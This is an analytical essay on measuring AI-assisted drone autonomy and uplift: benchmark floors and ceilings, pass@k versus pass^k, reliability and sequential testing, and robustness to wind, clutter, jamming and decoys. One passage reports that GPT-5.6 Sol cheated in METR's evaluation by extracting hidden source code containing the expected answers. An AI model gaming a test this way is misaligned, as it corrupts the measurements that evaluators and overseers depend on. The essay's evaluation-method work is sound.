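These scores will probably soon be out of date. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the models in either benchmark, briefly led a ranking of systems that control robots directly, ahead of specialised systems. It still pauses for seconds before each movement, which would be a serious handicap in flight.

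A study can depend less on any one success rule by setting its main criterion in advance and publishing the measurements behind it, such as how close each drone came to its target and whether the model detected that the drone had arrived. Readers who define success differently can then recalculate the score.

### Partial credit, floors and ceilings

If a test is so hard that almost everyone fails, it can't distinguish a weak performance from a nearly successful one. Statisticians call this a floor effect. In MissionBench, 18 of the 22 models succeeded on fewer than 10% of missions, and three never succeeded. Navaratnarajah and colleagues therefore also gave partial credit for progress. For most missions, their formula simplifies to

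progress = 1 − (final distance to the target ÷ starting distance),

with a minimum of 0. A drone that starts 100 metres away and finishes 20 metres away has made 80% progress, even if it fails the mission.

Partial credit can show improvement before a model completes any missions. Gemini Robotics 1.5 completed none, so its success rate was the same as that of a model that couldn't fly at all, but it made 36% progress on average, compared with 6% for random movements. The next version, 1.6, made 70% progress and completed 32% of the missions.

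Partial credit may reward the easy part of a job. GPT-5.4 made 45% progress but completed 2% of its missions. In an experiment on five missions, giving Gemini 3 Flash blurrier images increased its progress from 68% to 75% but cut its success rate from 57% to 43%. The blurry images were good enough for flying towards a target but not for reading what was on it. Gemini's results varied a lot from run to run, so those exact figures aren't very reliable, but progress and success rate plainly don't have to rise together.

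The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where nearly everyone passes and the test can't show further improvement. Drone-Bench's pass marks are close to that point now that a model has passed all five subtasks. Researchers can still measure how far a model exceeds the baseline, as they did in the real flight, where Fable 5's code followed a person more closely than the reference software did.

The highest success rate achievable in practice may also be below 100%. People flying MissionBench's drones with a keyboard completed 84.4% of the missions, while people limited to the models' text commands and still images completed 70.0%. These figures are rough because each condition had only two or three people, but the second is the fairer comparison for a model. The difference suggests that some of the gap between models and keyboard pilots comes from the interface.

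A test can hide a real effect in an uplift study if it is so hard that almost every team fails or so easy that almost every team passes. In this invented example, 20 teams with a model and 20 without one each take three tests of differing difficulty.

| Test | Pass without a model | Pass with a model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 5 points |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 35 points |
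| Hard | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 points |

The model is equally helpful in every test, but a study that used only the easy or the hard test would have found almost no benefit. The main result of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues had the same problem as the hard test. A pilot study can help researchers choose a pass mark that some but not most unaided teams will reach. Setting several pass marks of increasing difficulty is safer, because nobody knows beforehand how much the model will help.

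### A model's score and people's uplift

Each of these benchmark scores is a solo score, the success rate of a model working alone, so none of them measures uplift. The same solo score can go with very different amounts of uplift. In an invented example, a model working alone passes a drone test 60% of the time. Experienced engineers pass 90% of the time without the model and 92% with it, an uplift of 2 points. Novices go from 5% to 50%, an uplift of 45 points. The novices also do worse with the model than the model does alone, which can happen when people ignore good advice or break something that worked.

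People and models together can also do better than a model alone. Andon Labs' staff completed the whole surveillance mission with coding agents at a time when none of the 15 models could pass all five subtasks by itself. A person can supply what the model lacks, for example by seeing that an apparent doorway is really a wall. So a model with a low solo score may still be useful to someone who wants to build a drone.

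Finding out how much the coding agents helped the staff would take another group, comparable people who attempt the same five subtasks without AI.

Holder plausibly infers that if models can often complete such tasks from start to finish, they can readily help non-experts do so. This argument is strongest when the model needs no skilled supervision, since a novice then only has to ask for the work and run the result. It is weaker when the model sometimes fails. Holder accepts that the remaining failures would be hard to fix without prior knowledge, and a novice may not recognise them.

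An uplift study could use the same fixed standard with little change. Researchers could give Drone-Bench's subtasks to teams with and without a model, and compare the share of teams in each group that pass each one. This would show which parts of the job the model helps with, and the results could be compared with those of later studies that used the same pass marks. Repeated human attempts would be expensive, because each one needs a new team that hasn't seen the answer, whereas a model can repeat a simulated subtask ten times for little money.

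## The case for reliability over repeated flights

Anyone who plans to use a drone needs to know what it is likely to do on the next flight, and one success isn't enough to predict that. If the drone succeeds three times in ten, they can't say when they will finish the job or how many aircraft they will need. Measuring reliability also matters because the rare faults that prevent dependable use are the hardest to find and remove.

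Military and aviation testers have long worked on this principle. The US Department of Defense is supposed to hold every system to a reliability requirement before approving its purchase. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), systems that miss the requirement are less likely to complete their missions, may endanger the people relying on them, and need more repairs and spare parts. Civil aviation is far stricter. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They argue similarly that an AI agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

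The military record also shows that people use unreliable equipment. Of 52 major defence systems that Pentagon testers reported on between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full production. Aviation's reliability target exists to protect passengers and people on the ground, and a hostile drone operator may not care about either. Poor reliability therefore makes a capability harder to plan around, but it can still do harm.

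### At least once or every time

Suppose a drone succeeds on each flight with probability *p*, independently of the other flights. Its chance of failing all *k* flights is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding on all *k* flights is *p*^*k*.

| Success rate per flight | At least one success in ten flights | Ten successes in ten flights |
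|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 90% |

If a team reports only whether its drone succeeded at least once in ten flights, a drone with a 30% chance of success per flight will usually get the same result as one with a 90% chance. But the 90% drone is about 59,000 times as likely to succeed on all ten flights.

AI researchers call the at-least-once measure pass@*k* and the every-time measure pass^*k*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats pass@*k* as a measure of capability and pass^*k* as a measure of reliability. The right measure for a drone depends on its use. Success at least once may be enough for someone who can try again at little expense and without being noticed, but a job that takes ten flights and is ruined by one failure requires success every time.

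*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@*k* from a log of runs as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. The same method estimates pass^*k* as the share of groups in which every run succeeded. Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* is a common shortcut, but it tends to overestimate pass^*k* when the log is short. For the invented drone that succeeded on 14 of 20 calm flights, the shortcut gives a 2.8% chance of ten straight successes, while the group method gives 0.5%.

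### How many flights a claim needs

A drone with reliability *R* completes *n* flights without a failure with probability *R*^*n*. To support a claim that a drone is at least 90% reliable, testers can choose *n* so that a drone just below 90% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record. Solving *R*^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(*R*), rounded up, which is the number of failure-free flights needed for 95% confidence.

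| Reliability claimed | Flights needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Each further "nine" of reliability takes about ten times as many flights to demonstrate. By the same formula, three successes in three flights support a claim of only 37% reliability (0.37³ is about 0.05), and ten in ten support 74%.

A test that allows no failures will often fail good drones. A drone that is truly 95% reliable has only a 23% chance of completing 29 flights without a failure, so it would usually miss a 90% rating that it deserves. Testers can allow one failure if they fly 46 times, or two if they fly 61 times, but they have to choose the rule before the first flight. A team that keeps adding flights until the record looks good enough will eventually pass some drones by luck.

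### Finding and fixing rare faults

For equipment that runs for long periods, testers often use the mean time between failures, the total operating time divided by the number of failures. A drone that fails ten times in 100 hours has a mean of 10 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, its chance of flying for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/10), or 95% for a half-hour flight. Its chance of flying for 10 hours without a failure is only 37%, though the name can lead people to expect it.

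For drones that attempt one short task per flight, success probability is usually more informative than time flown without a fault, because a drone can fly smoothly for half an hour and still find the wrong post. Testers therefore have to agree on what counts as a failure, and the National Research Council wants military contracts to settle those definitions early.

Builders raise reliability by testing a system, working out why it failed, fixing the cause and testing again. Frequent faults tend to appear first. A fault that ruins one flight in five has an 89% chance of showing up within ten flights. One that ruins one flight in 200 has a 5% chance, and builders would have to fly 598 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

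Engineers describe this slowing progress with reliability growth models. In 1964 Duane, who was tracking tests of aircraft accessories, noticed that the cumulative number of failures followed a roughly straight line against testing time when both were on logarithmic scales. Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA after the US Army agency where the method originated. As the National Research Council sets it out, the failure rate after *T* hours of testing is

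λ(*T*) = μβ*T*^(β−1),

where μ sets the scale and β shows the direction. Reliability is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if it is above 1.

For example, if μ is 2 and β is 0.5, the model predicts 20 failures in the first 100 hours and another 20 in the next 300. The mean time between failures rises from 10 hours at the 100-hour point to 20 hours at the 400-hour point, so doubling it takes four times the total testing time.

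The curve is smooth, whereas real reliability jumps when a fix works and can fall when a fix introduces a new fault. The model also assumes that testing conditions don't change. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* recommends the model for tracking growth within one phase of testing, not across phases. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that is tested at low temperatures, where engineers find and fix faults, and then does worse in a hot test despite having fewer faults.

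Growth curves could show how an AI model helps a drone team. If the model gives the team a better design, the drone should do better in its first tests. If the model mainly helps the team diagnose failures, the drone may start no better but improve faster. The early design may matter more. The National Research Council found that commercial companies had generally succeeded by designing for reliability from the start, while the Department of Defense had mostly failed when it tried to raise low reliability through testing.

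Each fix also creates a new version of the system. If a team changes the software after flight 15 and then flies 14 more times without a failure, it hasn't shown that either version is 90% reliable, because neither has completed 29 flights.

### Repeats in one place

These test sizes assume that the flights are independent, which is doubtful for software. The National Research Council points out that code responds identically each time it supports the same operation. The randomness comes from the situations in which the code runs. Thirty flights down one corridor in the same light may repeat almost the same situation, so a perfect record shows mainly that the drone can handle that corridor.

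Statisticians can correct for this with an effective sample size. If testers make *n* flights, with *m* in each place, and outcomes in the same place have correlation *ρ*, the flights carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With ten flights in each of three places and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 flights carry about as much information as 5.5 independent ones. Flying once in each of 30 places would give an effective sample size of 30, but it would take more travel and setup.

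### Which sorties to count

A success rate also depends on its denominator. Testers could divide successes by the number of flights a team planned, launched or completed. A completed flight is one in which the drone reached the end of its route without crashing or turning back. In this invented example, the choice of denominator reverses the ranking of two teams.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
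| Sorties planned | 50 | 50 |
| Sorties launched | 40 | 25 |
| Sorties completed | 32 | 20 |
| Successes | 24 | 18 |
| Success rate per planned sortie | 48% | 36% |
| Success rate per launched sortie | 60% | 72% |
| Success rate per completed sortie | 75% | 90% |

Team B's drone does better once it is in the air, but half of its planned sorties never launch, perhaps because the software often fails its pre-flight checks. Someone relying on the drone for a particular day should look at planned sorties, while an engineer improving its flight performance will learn more from launched sorties. Completed sorties are a poor basis for comparison because they leave out crashes, which are some of the most important failures. It is safest to publish all four counts.

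Evaluators of AI models face the same problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model can complete with a given probability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

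### How consistent AI agents are

Research on AI agents gives the clearest recent evidence that a system can complete many more tasks at least once than it can complete every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks.

| Model | At least once in 20 runs | Every time in 20 runs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
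| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest at-least-once score. Claude Opus 5 had the highest every-time score, 47.5%, and GPT-6 Astra, only fifth on average success, came next with 46.9%. The every-time scores are probably somewhat too high because they are estimated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power. By direct count, GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

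GPT-6 Astra's results also show why the formula *p*^*k* can't be applied directly to an average success rate. If the model had succeeded at its average rate of 58.3% on every task, its chance of 20 straight successes would have been about 0.002%. Its much higher actual score means it was highly dependable on almost half the tasks and did badly on many of the others. A drone that averages 58% over many courses might likewise be dependable on some and useless on others, and an operator who can choose the course would want to know that.

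An agent can also be consistent by failing every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one category, only 2 of 13 agents got every decision right on all three attempts at even one task, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. Repeated attempts helped little there because the failures recurred.

Holder expects patchy success to become dependable soon, which is more likely if reliability improves as quickly as ability. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate in simulated customer service and barely visible on a set of general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in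 more ways and don't always choose the same one. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that some newer models may be more consistent, but those results come from different tasks, so they don't establish a trend.

METR's time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for the best public models of its time.

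METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that connects these figures. The horizon at success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β here describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which would put its horizon at about 9 minutes for 90% success and half a minute for 99%.

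Those last two numbers are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for any model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It also warns that a 50% horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of success on every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

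AI models may do less well on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate of even a perfectly reliable model.

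### An unreliable developer can build a reliable drone

Most of these results concern models that do a task afresh on every run. For drone autonomy, they are mainly relevant to how often a model produces working software when asked repeatedly, which is separate from how reliable the finished drone is.

AI agents are still inconsistent software developers. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

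This inconsistency, like the gap between best and average runs on Drone-Bench, matters less to a builder who can tell good programs from bad. Suppose a model writes ten drone programs and half of all their test flights succeed. If five programs always work and five never do, the builder can find a good one in a few flights and then has a fully reliable drone. If all ten programs work half the time, the builder gains nothing by choosing among them. Testers have to fly each program several times to tell these cases apart.

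Choosing the program with the best record also tends to overstate its reliability. If ten programs each succeed half the time, and a builder flies each one three times, there is a 74% chance that at least one will succeed on all three flights by luck. The builder should measure the chosen program's reliability only on new flights.

In an uplift study, each team should choose its final version before the reliability test. Differences between one team's flights will then reflect the reliability of its drone. Results will also differ between teams, partly because the model's development work is inconsistent.

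### The cost of repeated flights

The main objection to measuring reliability is that it takes many flights. If 20 teams each have to fly 29 times, the study needs 580 flights, with observers, charged batteries and repairs after crashes. A drone that never fails in its 29 flights supports a claim of only 90% reliability. Supporting a 99% claim for each drone would take 5,980 flights across the 20 teams.

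Uplift studies need fewer flights because they compare groups rather than certify each drone. Suppose teams' true success rates average 70% and typically differ from that average by 20 percentage points. Going from one flight per team to ten nearly halves the uncertainty in a group's average. Going from ten to thirty cuts the remaining uncertainty by only about a tenth, because most of it comes from differences between teams. Beyond about ten flights per team, money is usually better spent on recruiting more teams.

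If researchers do need a verdict on each drone, sequential testing can save flights by letting them stop once the evidence is strong enough. For example, they might want to distinguish a drone that succeeds on 90% of flights from one that succeeds on 70%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each success adds ln(0.9/0.7), about 0.25, to a running score, and each failure subtracts ln(0.3/0.1), about 1.10. The researchers pass the drone if the score reaches 2.94 and fail it if the score falls to −2.94. The test can therefore end after three flights if all of them fail, or after twelve if all of them succeed. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 41 flights, while this one takes roughly 20 to 25 on average if the drone's reliability is 70% or 90%.

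Stopping the test early saves flights but makes the reliability estimate less precise. A drone that is 90% reliable is much more likely to succeed in twelve out of twelve flights than one that is 70% reliable, but that result supports only a claim of at least 78% reliability at 95% confidence. A short test is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. Because the test stops when the results look unusually good or bad, the observed success rate tends to be too extreme, so researchers need special methods to estimate the true rate.

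Repeating runs automatically in simulation takes even less effort. METR runs a model six times on each of its tasks, for a total of about 1,000 runs. This should take about a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. A drone study could likewise run each team's finished software thousands of times in simulation, varying the starting position and sensor noise.

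Repeated simulated flights can reveal only the faults that the simulator can produce. They will miss a loose connector, an ageing battery or an overheating camera unless someone has included it in the simulation. The National Research Council notes that early laboratory tests can give a considerably longer mean time between failures than later field tests. Researchers can reduce this problem by running many simulations for every team and flying fewer real sorties with each drone, but a thousand simulated successes still can't support a claim that the real aircraft is 99.9% reliable.

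## The case for robustness to wind, clutter, jamming and decoys

Even a long run of successes in calm air can be a poor guide to how a drone will perform in wind. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) flew a 50-gram quadrotor through six gates indoors. With a standard controller, it completed nine of ten flights in still air and none of ten when four fans blew towards its path.

Builders can choose calm, open air for a test, but a drone in use may face wind and clutter, and a defender can add jamming and decoys. Reliable flight in the test doesn't show that the drone will work in those conditions.

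An operator who can wait for a still day avoids most of the wind, so a calm-air score is more relevant to them than to a rescue team that has to fly in a storm. But operators usually can't choose how a defender responds.

### What to vary and what to record

A stressor is anything that makes a task harder than in nominal conditions. Each stressor needs its own scale and measures.

| Stressor | What testers vary | What they record |
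|---|---|---|
| Wind | Wind speed and gusts | Tracking error (distance from the planned path) and success rate |
| Clutter | Density of obstacles | Collisions, including minor ones, and success rate |
| Jamming or other signal loss | Share of the flight without a radio link or satellite position | Completion rate and position error |
| Decoys | Number of decoys and how closely they resemble the target | Missed targets and false identifications, as separate rates |

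Testers can study signal loss without jamming by switching off the drone's own receiver for none, a quarter, half or all of a flight and recording how often the drone finishes. They should also vary when the outage starts, since losing position over an open field may matter less than losing it beside a wall.

A drone may face more or less stress than the testers intended. In another of the tests by Habel and colleagues, a person followed the drone with a single fan. The peak airspeed was 3.5 metres per second in flights with a controller designed to handle gusts, but 1.67 in flights with the standard controller. The gust-handling controller completed all ten flights and the standard controller completed six, so the gap might have been wider if both had faced the same wind.

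Tracking error alone can wrongly suggest that a drone flies better in wind, so it helps to record success too. The standard controller's typical tracking error fell from 19 centimetres in still air to 14.5 centimetres with the single fan, but its completed flights also fell, from nine to six. The fan course may have been easier to follow because it had four gates instead of six.

Combined scores can also hide partial success. Habel and colleagues average the shares of flights completed, gates passed and gates not hit, but set the result to zero if no flight finishes. With four fans, the standard controller missed 20 of 60 gates, hit the frame 20 times and finished no flights, so it scored zero. One completed flight would have raised its score to about 48%. Habel and colleagues also publish the separate counts, which are more informative.

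### Degradation curves

A degradation curve plots performance against the level of a stressor. It shows whether a drone gets gradually worse or works well up to some level and then fails.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, tested their own navigation system and four others in 16 simulated obstacle courses. They raised the target speed in steps, which gave each system less time to react, and ran 160 trials per system at each speed. The table gives the success rates of three of the systems.

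| Target speed | Zhang and colleagues' system | DiffPhys | Ego-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 97% | 71% | 71% |
| 5 m/s | 96% | 56% | 1% |
| 7 m/s | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| 9 m/s | 57% | 51% | 0% |

DiffPhys and Ego-Planner tied at 3 metres per second, so a test at that speed alone would have rated them equal. At 5 metres per second, DiffPhys succeeded in more than half its trials and Ego-Planner almost never did. A straight line between Ego-Planner's first two results suggests that it would succeed half the time at about 3.6 metres per second, but the true speed could be lower or higher. Testers should add more levels where the success rate drops most steeply.

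A success-rate curve can also look flat because the system avoids the harder conditions being tested. DiffPhys's actual speed levelled off near 3 metres per second even when its target speed was higher, which helps explain why its success rate fell so little.

### Retained performance

Retained performance is success under stress divided by success in nominal conditions, the robustness ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use. In the table above, DiffPhys retained 73% of its lowest-speed success rate at the highest speed, while the system by Zhang and colleagues retained 59%. However, the system by Zhang and colleagues had the higher success rate at every speed.

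The same thing can happen in an uplift study, as in this invented example.

| | Without a model | With a model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in calm air | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Success in wind | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Performance retained | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

The group with the model does better in both settings but keeps a smaller share of its performance in wind. Calling its drones "less robust" is correct by the ratio but could mislead readers into thinking they fly worse in wind. The 6-point uplift is the most relevant result for assessing danger in windy places. The ratio is more useful for working out what the model contributed, which here was mostly better flying in easy conditions.

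The ratio can also rise because a group does worse in calm conditions. If the group with the model had succeeded on only 60% of its calm flights and still 36% of its windy ones, its retained performance would have risen to 60% with no improvement in wind. Studies should therefore report both success rates beside the ratio.

Small differences under stress take many flights to detect. If all flights were independent, a study would need about 30 flights per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point difference in calm air at the usual 5% significance level. The 6-point difference in wind would take about 960 per group. A study with 30 windy flights per group would probably find no significant uplift in wind, even though the model helped a little.

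### Flights among trees

*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent field test of drone flight through clutter. It reports 93 flights through two Finnish forests by a drone that used lidar and openly available navigation software. The team improved the software after 33 flights, then flew the new version 15 times in each forest at each of two target speeds. These are the improved version's successes on a 60-metre route.

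| Target speed | Medium forest | Difficult forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 2 m/s | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Doubling the speed in the medium forest did not change the success rate. Moving to the difficult forest at low speed added three successful flights, which could easily be luck. Making both changes together cut the success rate to a third. Tests that changed only one condition at a time would not have revealed this drop.

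Some of that drop came from an unplanned stressor. The drone's propellers blew leaves off the ground, and the software treated them as obstacles. Leaves caused five of the ten failures in the difficult forest at the higher speed, and all three failures in the medium forest at the lower speed. Dry leaves were worse than damp ones, so the weather before a test could affect its result. Karhunen and colleagues recommend reporting such anomalies along with tree density and low branches.

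They also counted collisions that the drone survived, which revealed a risk that the success rate did not show. In the medium forest, the success rate was the same at both speeds, but collisions rose from two to nine, and two of the nine ended flights.

Few earlier studies allow this kind of comparison. Karhunen and colleagues reviewed ten studies with real forest flights, of which only four gave a success rate and only four gave the number of trees per hectare. Several described a single successful flight. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) later reported that a drone reached its goal on 12 of 15 flights through a very difficult forest at a target speed of 1 metre per second.

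Indoor flight tests can be easier than simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues made ten real flights at each of three speeds in each of four obstacle layouts, 120 in all. At 7 metres per second, their drone succeeded on 9 of 10 flights in the second most cluttered layout and 8 of 10 in the most cluttered. Its success rate at that speed in simulation was 74%, but the simulated courses were 64 metres long and the indoor one was only 15. In tests with moving obstacles, the drone avoided a single slow one in all ten real flights but succeeded in only 64 of 100 simulated flights with many. The real tests therefore don't show that it can handle moving obstacles in general.

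### Lost positioning and unfamiliar places

A drone that loses satellite positioning has to estimate its position from its other sensors. If testers judge success by that estimate, they may record a success when the drone has stopped in the wrong place. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone flew 18 outdoor trials with camera-based positioning towards a goal 25 metres ahead. Satellite measurements showed that its position estimate often drifted, by up to 3 metres. Karhunen and colleagues saw a smaller error when their original software recorded final heights of 1.00 and 0.98 metres for two flights, although the drone was visibly about 30 centimetres higher in one than in the other.

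Testers therefore need an independent record of the drone's position. They can also measure recovery by giving the drone a wrong starting position and recording how the error changes. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025), which describes the system that won the SPRIN-D Challenge, reports one flight in which the system started with a position error of about 32 metres and had found its true position by the end. Two of the other listed flights ended because of a low battery, which is a reason to record why each unfinished flight ended as well as the completion rate.

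The wind tests by Habel and colleagues don't cover signal loss. Motion-capture cameras around the room gave the drone its position, and a separate computer sent it commands. The drone's good results in wind depended on both connections working.

Drone racing has gradually moved away from external tracking equipment. In 2023 the racing drone Swift beat human champions in a controlled indoor arena. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that won a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, where it beat the other AI teams and three human world champions without external tracking. *On Your Own* (2025) also reports professional-level racing in arenas without tracking equipment. A tournament win is good evidence that a system can work at a new venue, but it gives a ranking rather than a success rate.

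Flying an unfamiliar course is a further step. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a single controller that flew new racetracks in simulation and on a real drone without extra training for each track.

The best measurements of how much performance drops between familiar and unfamiliar places come from simulation. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment that trained two systems to fly through a gate using camera images from three venues, then tested them at a fourth, a swimming pool. The basic system's success rate fell from 41.7% at the familiar venues to 25.0% at the pool. The success rate of a version that also received a description of the task fell from 63.3% to 36.7%. The second system did better in both settings, but the two kept similar shares of their familiar-venue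 success rates, 60% and 58%.

Even that advantage at the pool is uncertain. Mitra and colleagues compared six versions of the second system with different training settings, and success at the pool ranged from 23% to 43%. That 20-point spread is larger than the 12-point difference between the two original systems.

### Two error rates for decoys

When a drone looks for targets among decoys, its missed-target rate is the share of real targets it fails to identify, and its false-identification rate is the share of decoys it identifies as real. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake the drone makes. For example, a fire-spotting drone that passes 50 wildfires and 50 barbecues is 50% accurate whether it reports all 100 as wildfires and misses none, or reports nothing and misses all 50 wildfires.

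Many detection systems can trade missed targets for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how confident the software must be before it reports a target. Testers should therefore measure both error rates at several confidence settings, or fix the setting before the test. Otherwise a team can improve the rate it plans to publish by letting the other get worse.

The number of decoys also affects how far an operator can trust a report. A drone that misses 10% of wildfires and reports 10% of barbecues as wildfires will make 45 correct reports and 5 false ones if it passes 50 of each. If it passes 10 wildfires and 90 barbecues, it will make 9 correct reports and 9 false ones. Half of its reports are then wrong, even though it is no worse at telling the two apart.

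A civilian competition tried to test both errors, missing a real target and responding to a decoy, in the field. According to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*, a team's autonomous system had to find and put out a dangerous fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres within ten minutes, without disturbing decoy fires such as barbecues and campfires. Nobody won the grand prize, and Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* reports that the defence company Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires at the June 2026 finals in Alaska.

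Two misses are not enough to estimate an error rate, since a system that finds half of all fires will miss two in a row a quarter of the time. They also provide no evidence about whether the system can tell fires from decoys such as barbecues, because a system that detects nothing will ignore both.

Whether missed or false detections do more harm depends on the job. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a four-legged robot watches a small drone and supplies its position. The software favours missed detections over false ones because a missing reading leaves the drone to coast for a moment, while a wrong reading can destabilise it. A fire service might prefer some false alarms to a missed fire. For a hostile operator, missed targets reduce the chance of success, while false identifications waste flights and may endanger bystanders.

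Ordinary objects can also act as decoys. In *SkyDreamer* (2025), a racing drone completed 75 real-world laps in 15 flights without a crash. However, for one type of gate, the researchers had to cover part of the room because the vision software kept mistaking that area for a gate. The perfect success rate doesn't reflect this weakness. Where no decoys have been planted and ordinary objects are too numerous to count, testers can't calculate the share of decoys mistaken for targets, but they can count false identifications per flight or per hour.

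### Average and worst-case scores

After testing a drone under several stressors, researchers have to decide how to combine the results. *AeroBridge-TTA* (Lyu, 2026) compared a fixed controller with one that adjusted itself during flight. It tested them in 13 simulated conditions, with 60 flights in each. The table lists five of the conditions and the average of all 13.

| Condition | Fixed controller | Adjusting controller |
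|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% | 100% |
| Strong wind | 95% | 97% |
| Long control delay | 28% | 40% |
| Drone 40% heavier | 23% | 57% |
| Extra weight, drag, delay and wind together | 5% | 38% |
| Average of all 13 | 75% | 83% |

The two controllers' averages are only 8 points apart, but their scores in the worst condition are 33 points apart. A plain average treats every condition as equally common, which is rarely true. For weather, it is better to weight each success rate by how often the condition is likely to occur. If the combined condition came up on one flight in ten and the rest were nominal, the fixed controller would succeed on 90.5% of flights and the adjusting one on 93.8%. The worst-case score is more useful when an opponent can choose the conditions, because if a defender could create the worst condition every time, the rates would be 5% and 38%.

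Worst-case scores tend to be too low when they come from few flights. Suppose a drone's true success rate is 80% in each of 13 conditions, and testers fly it ten times in each. It has an 81% chance of succeeding on six or fewer flights in at least one condition. Testers should repeat the worst condition with new flights before reporting its score. The adjusting controller's lowest score was 38%, but Lyu recorded 63% in a separate batch of 30 flights under the same combined condition.

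Combined tests also make it harder to tell what caused a failure. In a milder combination, the fixed controller succeeded on 52% of flights. It had succeeded on at least 90% with the same extra weight alone, with the same wind alone, and with more drag than in the combination. But Lyu didn't test the combination's control delay by itself, so the delay alone might explain much of the drop.

The full solution is to test every combination, but four stressors at three levels each make 81 combinations, or 810 flights at ten flights per combination. Testers can cut this to 90 flights by choosing nine combinations in which each level of a stressor appears once with each level of every other stressor. This can reveal a pair of stressors that seems especially damaging, but it can't reliably separate the pair's effect from the effects of the other stressors present, so testers should follow up with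 more flights.

### Choosing the stressors

Researchers can make almost any drone look fragile by adding stress until it fails. Lyu left out a condition in which the drone carried 50% extra mass, since the rotors couldn't produce enough thrust and both controllers scored zero. Including it would have made the two controllers' worst-case scores equal, so a robustness score may reflect the researchers' choice of conditions more than the drone.

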